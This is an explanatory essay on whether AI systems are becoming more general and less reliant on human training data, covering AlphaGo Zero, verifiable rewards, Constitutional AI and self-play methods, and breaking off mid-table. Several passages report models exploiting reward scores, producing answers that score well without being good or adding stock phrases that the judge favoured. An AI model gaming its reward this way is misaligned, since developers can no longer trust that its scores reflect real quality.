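# Are AI systems becoming more general and less dependent on human training, and what can be inferred five to twenty years ahead?

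## What it means for AI to be more general and to need less human training

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, finding a bug in a program or choosing a chess move. For most of the field's history, each system did one such task. People prepared it by writing rules or, later, by collecting thousands of examples with the right answers attached. The leading systems of 2026 are language models, which learn mainly from text, and a single model can translate the letter, look for the bug and attempt the chess game. These models also learn part of their skill from automatic checks instead of human examples.

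People planning school curricula, pension systems or laws for the next five to twenty years have reason to ask whether AI is becoming more general and less dependent on human training, and whether these changes will continue. But "general" and "human training" each cover several things, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

### Breadth, unfamiliar tasks and speed of learning

People who call an AI system general usually mean that it does many different tasks acceptably well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose scale appears in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grade this breadth in five levels by the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their top level covers every cognitive task that people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which had only the values "narrow" and "general".

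Breadth differs from skill, since a chess program can beat every human player and do nothing else. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in one score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Each of ten areas of cognition is worth 10 points, so a system with perfect mathematics and no other ability would score 10 out of 100. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scored 27, with points in six of the ten areas. Its 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57, with points in nine. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

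A system can perform many tasks because its developers prepared it for each one, so its breadth is weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody foresaw. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of ANALOGY, a program Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles from human intelligence tests. Evans worked out how to solve the puzzles and coded the method, so the intelligence was his rather than the program's. Chollet therefore separates tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers, and grades systems by how far they generalize. An image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization when it sorts new ones. A robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee shows broad generalization. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only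 abstract features with past experience. In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. Concern that systems may be prepared for the tasks used to test them also leads Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, to ask for private test questions that are not in any model's training data.

Speed of learning is a separate matter. Chollet's central objection to ordinary test scores is that they hide how well a system learns, because experimenters can raise its skill as much as they like with unlimited training data. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues, by contrast, treated GPT-4's success on novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law as a form of general intelligence.

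The ARC-AGI-3 test is designed to measure learning speed directly. Players are given small turn-based games without instructions, and the test counts the actions they need to finish each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 2026 model with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Its best score with that software was 99.9%, against 62.7% with a simpler set-up in which it had to rely on its own notes. This is fast learning by any ordinary standard, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the action count excludes everything the model learned before its first move.

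Some researchers reject human ability as the standard for generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a clearer measure. Chollet partly agrees, and calls generality defined by human experience "general" only in a limited sense. The objection matters much less for questions about society, because the tasks at stake are the ones people do. A workable definition of generality is therefore the range of tasks one system can do, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, with speed of learning measured separately.

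### What people supply to training

Human input is anything people contribute to making an AI system. A model that learns to solve algebra problems could draw on six kinds of human input.

| Kind of human input | What people supply in the algebra case |
|---|---|
| Text | Textbooks, web pages and solved exercises, written for other people to read |
| Labels | A category or answer attached to each example, such as "quadratic" |
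| Demonstrations | Worked solutions for the model to imitate |
| Judgements of quality | A choice between two of the model's explanations |
| Tasks and scoring rules | New problems, an answer key and a program that marks the answers |
| Research labour | The design of the model, the training method and the experiments |

Suppose the model should solve equations such as 2x + 3 = 11. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human-made text. Nobody has to label the text, because the word that comes next shows whether the prediction was right. The text includes plenty of algebra. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion words or pieces of words from web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of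 mathematics and code.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given 2x + 3 = 11, it might write x = 4, or it might write ten more exercises like those in a textbook. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows actual output from a large base model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with irrelevant text about the governor of Florida and the calendar for 2009.

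Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, such as solving 2x + 3 = 11 by subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 2 to get x = 4. The model learns to predict these solutions much as it learned to predict web pages, which teaches it to respond to a question with an answer. Guo and colleagues argue, however, that imitation limits a model to the level of its human examples, and that written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them.

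In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model towards attempts that score higher. One way to score attempts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score. This method suits qualities that no simple rule captures, such as whether an explanation is clear. However, the second model only approximates human judgement, so the model in training may find answers that score well without being good.

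Algebra allows a simpler score. If the correct answer is x = 4, a program can return 1 when the final answer matches and 0 otherwise. A score computed this way is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) named the method of training on these rewards, in which a checking function replaces the model of human preferences.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by this method, with no human worked solutions after pretraining. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure rated each attempt against the rest of its group:

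rating = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach x = 4, the average score for correctness is 0.25. Each correct attempt then rates about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the reasoning that led to right answers becomes more likely next time. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their correctness scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Over the whole training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues had rewarded correct answers and a required format, and had not told the model to check its work.

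R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations, but its training still used a great deal of human input. People had written most of the pretraining text, the 26,000 mathematics questions and their known answers came from exams and competitions, and researchers designed the procedure. Guo and colleagues also left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, they used human annotators to make the reasoning more readable and to supply examples for tasks that had no reliable automatic score.

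### Less of one input, more of another

The use of human-written demonstrations to train AI models has changed quickly. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI recruited about 40 labellers, who wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Two years later, the Tülu 3 team fine-tuned its model on about a million examples, most of them generated by other AI models. R1-Zero was trained without any demonstrations. These examples illustrate a shift, but they can't show how large it is, because the three projects had different aims and the companies with the strongest models do not publish their full training methods.

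Over the same period, a market developed for tasks and scoring rules. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy practice environments for AI models. These environments are imitation spreadsheets, shopping sites and code repositories, each with tasks and an automatic grader. Most quoted prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. Firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell environments too. An expert who might once have written the solution to a problem may now be paid to write the problem and its marking scheme.

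The claim that "AI needs less human training" is incomplete without specifying which human input is meant. It could also refer either to the total amount of human work or to the amount behind each unit of training. Total spending on human work could rise while the amount per unit falls, because a demonstration gives the model one solution to copy, while a problem with an automatic marker can support any number of attempts. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to make. AI can also help make the tasks. Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate tests for programming problems, then filtered the tests using programs already known to be right or wrong.

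### From labelled examples to the agents of 2026

In September 2021, a panel of 17 scholars published a report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project. In the chapter on general AI, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, they wrote that "all of today's state-of-the-art AI applications are examples of narrow AI". Most successful systems of the preceding years had relied at least partly on examples labelled by people. The panel's main example of a narrow system was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could only play Go. Its successors needed far less human help, and AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, without human games. The panel noted that the method was general, but each trained player was still tied to its own game.

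Text-trained models broke that pattern. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave the public a single model that would respond to almost any written request. From 2024 companies added large amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and then on longer jobs. This led to the agents of 2026, models that work through many steps by running programs, searching documents or operating software. Lambert reports that developers of several recent systems first train separate specialists, nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. The final model is broad, but that doesn't show how well it copes with work that none of the specialists practised.

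The panel's description was fair when it appeared, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been wrong about 2026. The panel did not treat it as a forecast, and the same chapter named text-trained models as a promising route to more general systems. People who looked at research as well as products could therefore see the direction. This is still one case, picked with hindsight, and a sceptic could point to technologies that stalled after a promising start.

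### The argument and the evidence for it

The case for planning around the direction of AI can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems are becoming more general.
2. They are becoming less dependent on human input.
3. The causes of both trends will persist over much of the next five to twenty years.
4. Plans for that period should therefore rest on the trajectory of AI and not on its present performance.

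Test scores across many fields help show whether AI is becoming more general, especially scores on tasks that developers could not have seen. Time horizons also help, by measuring the length of tasks a model can finish in terms of how long a skilled person would take. Tests are plentiful and their results are easy to compare, but companies can train models for them. Observations of paid work and new scientific results are harder to game but take longer to gather.

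The clearest evidence on human input comes from experiments that train similar systems with and without human examples and keep everything else as equal as possible. Records of data, contracts and spending show which human inputs companies still use in practice. Research labour is the hardest input to observe from outside, so most evidence on it has to come from measurements within AI companies.

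Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. AlphaGo Zero cut human input without becoming general, and a company could make a model broader by paying people to write more tasks. The connection between the two matters most for the claim about persistence. If breadth grows only as fast as experts can write and check new tasks, the supply of experts limits the pace. That limit loosens if models can increasingly produce and grade their own tasks, and computing power, money and research ideas then matter more. The relevant evidence on which of these will hold in 2036 is the history of the trends and their causes, together with forecasting models, expert opinion and the record of earlier forecasts, because no test of a current model can settle the question.

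The conclusion does not require certainty about any of this. A plan based on AI's present performance also assumes that AI in 2036 will resemble AI in 2026, and that forecast needs evidence too. Even an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities leaves open how quickly firms, schools and governments will use it. Evidence on that has to come from how capable technologies spread.

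## Experiments in games: learning with and without human examples

Board games provide the cleanest comparison between learning with and without human examples, because researchers could train the same network once on human games and once on its own games, then compare the two players. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, published four game-playing systems that relied on less and less human knowledge. These experiments predate ChatGPT, and their networks do nothing but play games.

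Go made the comparison possible. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No program can check every continuation, so it needs a way to select which moves to examine.

AlphaGo, the first of the four systems, got that sense from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 of these games. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. This one learned to predict the human player's next move and was right 57% of the time. After another day of training through self-play, against earlier versions of itself, the network beat the original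 in more than 80% of games. However, the original network worked better as part of the complete AlphaGo program, which also looked ahead. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to favour a single best one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it by repeating five steps:

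1. The network takes in a board position and gives each possible move a probability, p. It also gives an estimate, v, of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A tree search tests these proposals by running 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined, where the network supplies a new p and v. The search then updates the average value of every move along that line.
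3. The search turns the number of visits to each move into improved probabilities, π, and the program chooses its move from these.
4. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches.

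In step 2, each simulation scores the available moves by adding a bonus to each move's average value so far, then follows the move with the highest score. The bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but keeps choosing them often only if they lead to good positions.

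Suppose the network gives moves A and B a probability of 50% each. The search looks ahead and finds that A usually leads to a lost position, so 320 of the 1,600 simulations go through A and 1,280 go through B. The improved probabilities are 20% for A and 80% for B, and the program reaches them without a human telling it that B is better.

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

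loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If the network estimates v = 0.6, the error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 when the player wins and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 when the player loses, so confident mistakes produce much larger errors.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search, and Σ means a sum over all moves a. In the example, the network's even split gives 0.69. If the network instead gave 20% and 80%, matching the search, the term would fall to 0.50, the lowest value possible for that target.

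In the third term, θ is the set of all the network's adjustable values, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant c was 0.0001. This small penalty on large values makes the network less likely to memorise particular games instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

The loop works because searching ahead makes a player stronger. In a later and larger version of AlphaGo Zero, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. The network could therefore always learn from a stronger player, which was itself with search, and the search improved as the network did.

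After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 70 hours it played complex, balanced games and had rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals use. It learned ladders late, although these long zigzag captures are among the first things people learn.

### The same network trained on human games

The main training run took about 3 days and produced 4.9 million games. To find out what human games would have added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design, also for 3 days, to predict the moves in a large collection of human amateur games. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

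The human-trained network remained better at predicting people. On a separate set of professional games, it gave its highest probability to the move actually played in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. These results fit together once the two training targets are compared. A network trained to predict human moves scores well by predicting a common human mistake, whereas the self-taught network was trained towards moves that had held up under search. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's main text gives the opposite ranking, but its table of errors is clear.)

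The comparison did not use equal amounts of data. Self-play generated 4.9 million games, while the human collection behind the original AlphaGo held 160,000. A much larger human collection might have narrowed the performance gap, but one advantage of self-play is that a program can generate more games whenever it needs them.

AlphaGo Zero's two matches against earlier versions of AlphaGo are better known, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of human examples. In one, after 3 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested the old and new designs on identical data, the new one was roughly 1,200 Elo points stronger. That difference alone would be expected to produce about 999 wins in 1,000 games.

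The other match was against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training on human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million of its own games, won by 89 to 11. This suggests that even starting with human games can limit a system. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and fast simulated playouts, and any of these differences could have contributed to its defeat. The evidence is therefore stronger against imitation alone than against imitation followed by self-play.

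### From one game to many

Training without human game records also made the method easier to apply to other games. Go records and handcrafted Go features don't help a system learn chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same training loop to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The researchers removed a remaining piece of Go knowledge, that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference, and allowed for draws. They kept almost all other settings the same across the games.

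In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. People had refined programs of this kind for decades. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, which can make the effort seem smaller than it was. During training, 5,000 specialised chips generated games, and the full chess run used 44 million games. The hours are also only a rough guide. The time reported for overtaking the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol is 8 hours in the 2017 paper but 30 hours in DeepMind (2018).

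MuZero also learned without being given most of the rules. AlphaZero's search had used an exact simulator to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the simulator with a learned one. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into an internal summary, another predicts how an action will change that summary and what reward will follow, and a third proposes moves and estimates their value. Training requires the summary only to support good predictions of moves, rewards and results, not to reproduce the board.

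MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also outscored a human tester on 51 of 57 Atari video games.

| System | Human games used | Rules supplied | Number of games mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 160,000 | Yes, plus handcrafted features | 1 (Go) |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Yes, plus the board's symmetries | 1 (Go) |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Yes | 3 (Go, chess, shogi) |
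| MuZero (2019) | None | Only the legal moves in the current position; the real game still returned results | 3 board games, and 51 Atari games above a human tester's score |

The table shows both trends, but its last column counts the games each method could learn, not the games a single trained system could play. AlphaZero and MuZero had to be trained anew for each game, so an AlphaZero system trained on chess was still as narrow as AlphaGo.

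### Why self-play worked, and what open-ended work lacks

Silver and colleagues said their approach applies most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Such games meet four conditions that self-play depends on. Much human work, such as designing a new school mathematics curriculum, does not meet them.

Go has exact rules, so a program can know what position will follow from any move. This makes deep search reliable, and the search supplies a better training target at every move. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* interview contrasts this with the training of language models, which often has to work out which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to a right answer. MuZero shows that a system can learn the rules for itself. In Go, its learned model supported searches up to 100 times longer than those used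 in training, but in Atari games the benefit of longer searches soon levelled off, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought might reflect a less accurate model. Unlike in Go, no one has an exact model of how a class of twelve-year-olds will respond to a new way of teaching fractions.

Simulated games were also fast, and losing one harmed nobody. AlphaGo Zero completed about 19 games per second on average during the 3-day run. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames for each game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. In contrast, one trial of a school curriculum takes a school year, and a bad curriculum harms students.

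A game of Go has an unambiguous winner if the scoring rules are precise. The usual human scoring systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the researchers trained the system with a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position. A curriculum has no comparable score. Test results are available, but teachers and parents may also care about curiosity or confidence, and training a system only on test results would not reward it for protecting either.

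Finally, self-play provides an opponent that improves in step with the learner. A beginner who played only a champion would lose every game, and would learn as little as R1-Zero did from questions on which all 16 attempts failed. Against an equal opponent, the learner wins some games and loses others at every stage of training. Single-player tasks do not adjust their difficulty to the learner in this way. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring any points, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester 4,753. A training curriculum has no opponent to set the difficulty either, so someone has to choose suitable problems.

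Some valuable work meets part of the list. Mathematics and code often allow verifiable rewards, so researchers have tried forms of self-play with language models. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "structured problems" such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. They did not suggest that the method was ready for work without a clear structure.

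The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), interpreted the result more broadly, as suggesting that systems based on reinforcement learning can do "much better than those that rely on human expertise". For games that meet the four conditions, the experiments support him. Human examples can be unnecessary, and training a system only to imitate them can limit its performance. Even in these games, people supplied the game, the scoring rule and the research that produced the learning method.

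## Experiments with language models: replacing human examples and human grading

Most language tasks lack at least one of the conditions that let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games, so researchers have removed human input from language model training one piece at a time. They have replaced human judges with AI judges, worked solutions with automatic checks, and human-written problems with problems that a model sets for itself. All of these experiments started from models pretrained on human text, but in a few others researchers have removed that text too.

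### AI judges in place of human judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of human comparisons between answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether an AI could make some of these comparisons. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles for the AI to judge answers by, which replaced human labels for harmful answers. Under one principle, the AI had to prefer the reply more typical of "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

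Training had two stages. First, a model answered prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against hacking. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate AI judge picked the less harmful one. Reinforcement learning then worked as it does with human feedback, except that the AI's choices replaced people's judgements of harm.

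The AI judge made all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, but people still made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The model that produced the first answers had also learned to be helpful from human feedback.

Paid human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. The comparison was a little uneven because the older human labels had often favored evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while raters in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a clearer goal rather than better judging. With too much training, the assistant also became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", because training had reinforced wording that scored well. This is also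 a risk with human feedback.

DeepSeek later used an AI judge for general helpfulness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's earlier model V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. It used the resulting score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that the model could exploit the score if training on it went on longer. AI judges make comparisons cheap, but they don't remove this limit on how much a company can train a model against their preferences.

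### Automatic checks in place of worked solutions

A verifiable reward is harder to exploit. R1-Zero learned from such rewards, with each answer rated against the rest of its group. Suppose the model writes four answers to 2x + 3 = 11 and three of them reach x = 4. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433:

- Each correct answer rates (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = +0.58.
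- The wrong answer rates (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = −1.73.

On a question the model usually gets right, a rare mistake therefore has the largest effect, just as a rare success does on a hard question. Comparing answers within the group also saves computation, because an older method needed a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well the model should do.

The ratings then enter a formula that the training procedure tries to make as large as possible:

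value of an answer = min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × KL

A is the answer's rating. The ratio ρ is the probability of the answer under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a correct answer with A = 0.58 has become 1.5 times as likely, ρ times A is 0.87, while the clipped ratio times A is 0.70. The formula uses the smaller product, so making the answer even more likely would not increase it. KL measures how much the model differs from a recent copy of itself, and β, which was 0.001, sets the size of the penalty for that difference. These limits keep a few lucky answers from changing the model drastically.

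R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek's reasoning dataset contained roughly 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. R1-Zero's score of 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, given earlier, was for single answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

Further examples still mattered in DeepSeek's later versions. To make R1's answers more readable and useful, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of solutions written in a natural style, then added more reinforcement learning, general examples and preference scores.

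| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | Base model after fine-tuning on readable solutions | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

All the extra material raised scores by 2 points in mathematics and lowered them by 4 in science, but it raised them by 37 for following instructions and 63 for open-ended requests. The last gain may be inflated, because an AI judge scores AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended requests, and R1 had trained on an AI judge's preferences. Even so, human-style examples made a large difference only where a program could not check the answer. *LongZero* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the standard method for training models to reason, but DeepSeek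 considered it an open problem to extend the method to tasks such as writing.

### Problems that models set for themselves

R1-Zero still needed questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write its own problems and then solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the input 4 gives the output 11. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 11, or work out the program from examples. Running the code supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

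The model also needs a reason to write useful problems. Zhao and colleagues let it try each problem several times and scored the problem by the share of successful attempts, s:

- The score is 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, because the problem is impossible or too easy.
- Otherwise the score is 1 − s.

A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts scores 0.75, and one it solves in 6 of 8 scores 0.25. As the model improves, old problems score lower and it has to write harder ones. This rising difficulty replaces the equally strong opponent used in Go training.

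The experiment started from pretrained Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. After practising on coding problems it wrote itself, one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable values) scored 10.9 points higher on average in mathematics, and a version specialised in code scored 15.2 points higher. Across mathematics and coding, the best version averaged 1.8 points more than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. But "zero data" refers only to training after pretraining. People had written most of the text and code the models learned from, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem and the scoring rule.

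Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so R-Zero (Chengsong Huang and others, 2025) treats the solver's most common answer as correct. A separate copy of the model writes the questions and receives a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, less a penalty for repetition, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that match the common answer. The reward is highest when half of them match. Yu, Liang and colleagues reran R-Zero on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025). The model's average score over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 49.9 to 53.7. The obvious danger is that training will reward a wrong answer if it is the most common one, as when 6 of 10 attempts make the same error.

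The same approach can work with pictures. *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model about 9,000 unlabelled images and had it write and answer questions about them. Its average score rose from 49.9 to 51.9, compared with 50.8 after training on human questions and answers for the same images. A smaller model stopped improving after one round. *MM-Zero* (2026) needs no existing images, because one copy of the model writes code that draws them.

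Majority voting fails for a travel plan or a short story, because no two answers match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, looked for a training signal that needs neither a correct answer nor a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The method then measures how far the hint changes the generator's view of its unaided answer:

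δ = average over the answer of [log p(next piece of text, without hint) − log p(next piece of text, with hint)]

If the generator gave a word a probability of 0.5 before reading the hint and 0.25 afterwards, that word contributes log 2, or 0.69, to δ. A large δ suggests that the request was difficult and the hint informative. The proposer trains to produce a large δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The generator trains to prefer its hinted answers to its unaided ones, so that it can later do as well without help. Huang and colleagues train it only on the half of the pairs with lower δ, since a hint that changes an answer completely may have revealed the solution.

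After two rounds of G-Zero, the average score of a pretrained Qwen model rose from 33.95 to 35.43, and that of a Llama model from Meta rose from 42.77 to 43.90. R-Zero improved Qwen's mathematics more than G-Zero did, but it made both models worse at conversation and at following instructions, and lowered both averages. G-Zero's gains are encouraging but small, and four of the seven scores in each average come from one instruction-following test. G-Zero also never checks that an answer written with a hint is better than one written without it. Human input remained in the pretraining text, in the earlier fine-tuning of the Llama model, and in a prompt that listed the kinds of request the model should invent, from emails to ethical questions.

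### Pretraining without human text

Every model described so far had learned from human text before its first exercise. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started instead with two small networks whose parameters were random. They repeated four steps:

1. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation.
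2. A computer runs the programs, and each produces a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255.
3. A learner trains to predict each number from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.
4. The generator earns a higher score for programs that help the learner improve, and adjusts towards them.

The difficult part was deciding which programs help. Cowsik and colleagues checked whether learning from a sequence would move the learner's parameters along the line of their recent changes. A sequence the learner has already mastered hardly moves them, and random numbers move them in no consistent direction, so both score poorly. Rewarding sequences for being hard to predict would have favoured random numbers, from which nothing can be learned. By round 512 the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers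 estimate that choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

The learner never trained on real text, images or sound, but it became better at predicting all of them. Its error fell with the amount of computation, C, along a smooth curve:

error = E + A × C^(−b)

E is the level that the error approaches but never falls below, A is a constant, and b sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. For self-play, b was 0.123 on web text, so ten times the computation removed about 25% of the error above E. Published values for ordinary pretraining on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or about 10% to 20%. However, E has to be higher for self-play, because computation alone cannot reveal facts such as who was US president in 2006, so the larger b doesn't mean that self-play produced a better language model. The learner can pick up structure that many kinds of data share, such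 as repetition and nesting.

The experiment is a long way from producing a usable model. Its networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, about 27,000 times as many. The researchers also still used some natural data, because they chose settings such as the learning rate based on results on web text and DNA. Training on human-designed artificial grammars worked better than self-play for predicting text and code, but worse for images and sound.

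Self-play may be more practical as preparation for ordinary pretraining. Compared with a network that began with random parameters, one that began with self-play needed 28% less image data and 35% less audio data before it stopped improving. However, final quality differed little, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play. The result makes it plausible that computation can replace some of the human text used in training, but it does not suggest that a model could learn facts about the world without data from the world.

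### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If a base model already contains the skills that later training brings out, then removing human examples from the later stages is less impressive than it looks. Researchers examine whether it does using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

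In this invented example, reinforcement learning makes a model much more reliable on problem A but costs it the ability to solve problem B:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
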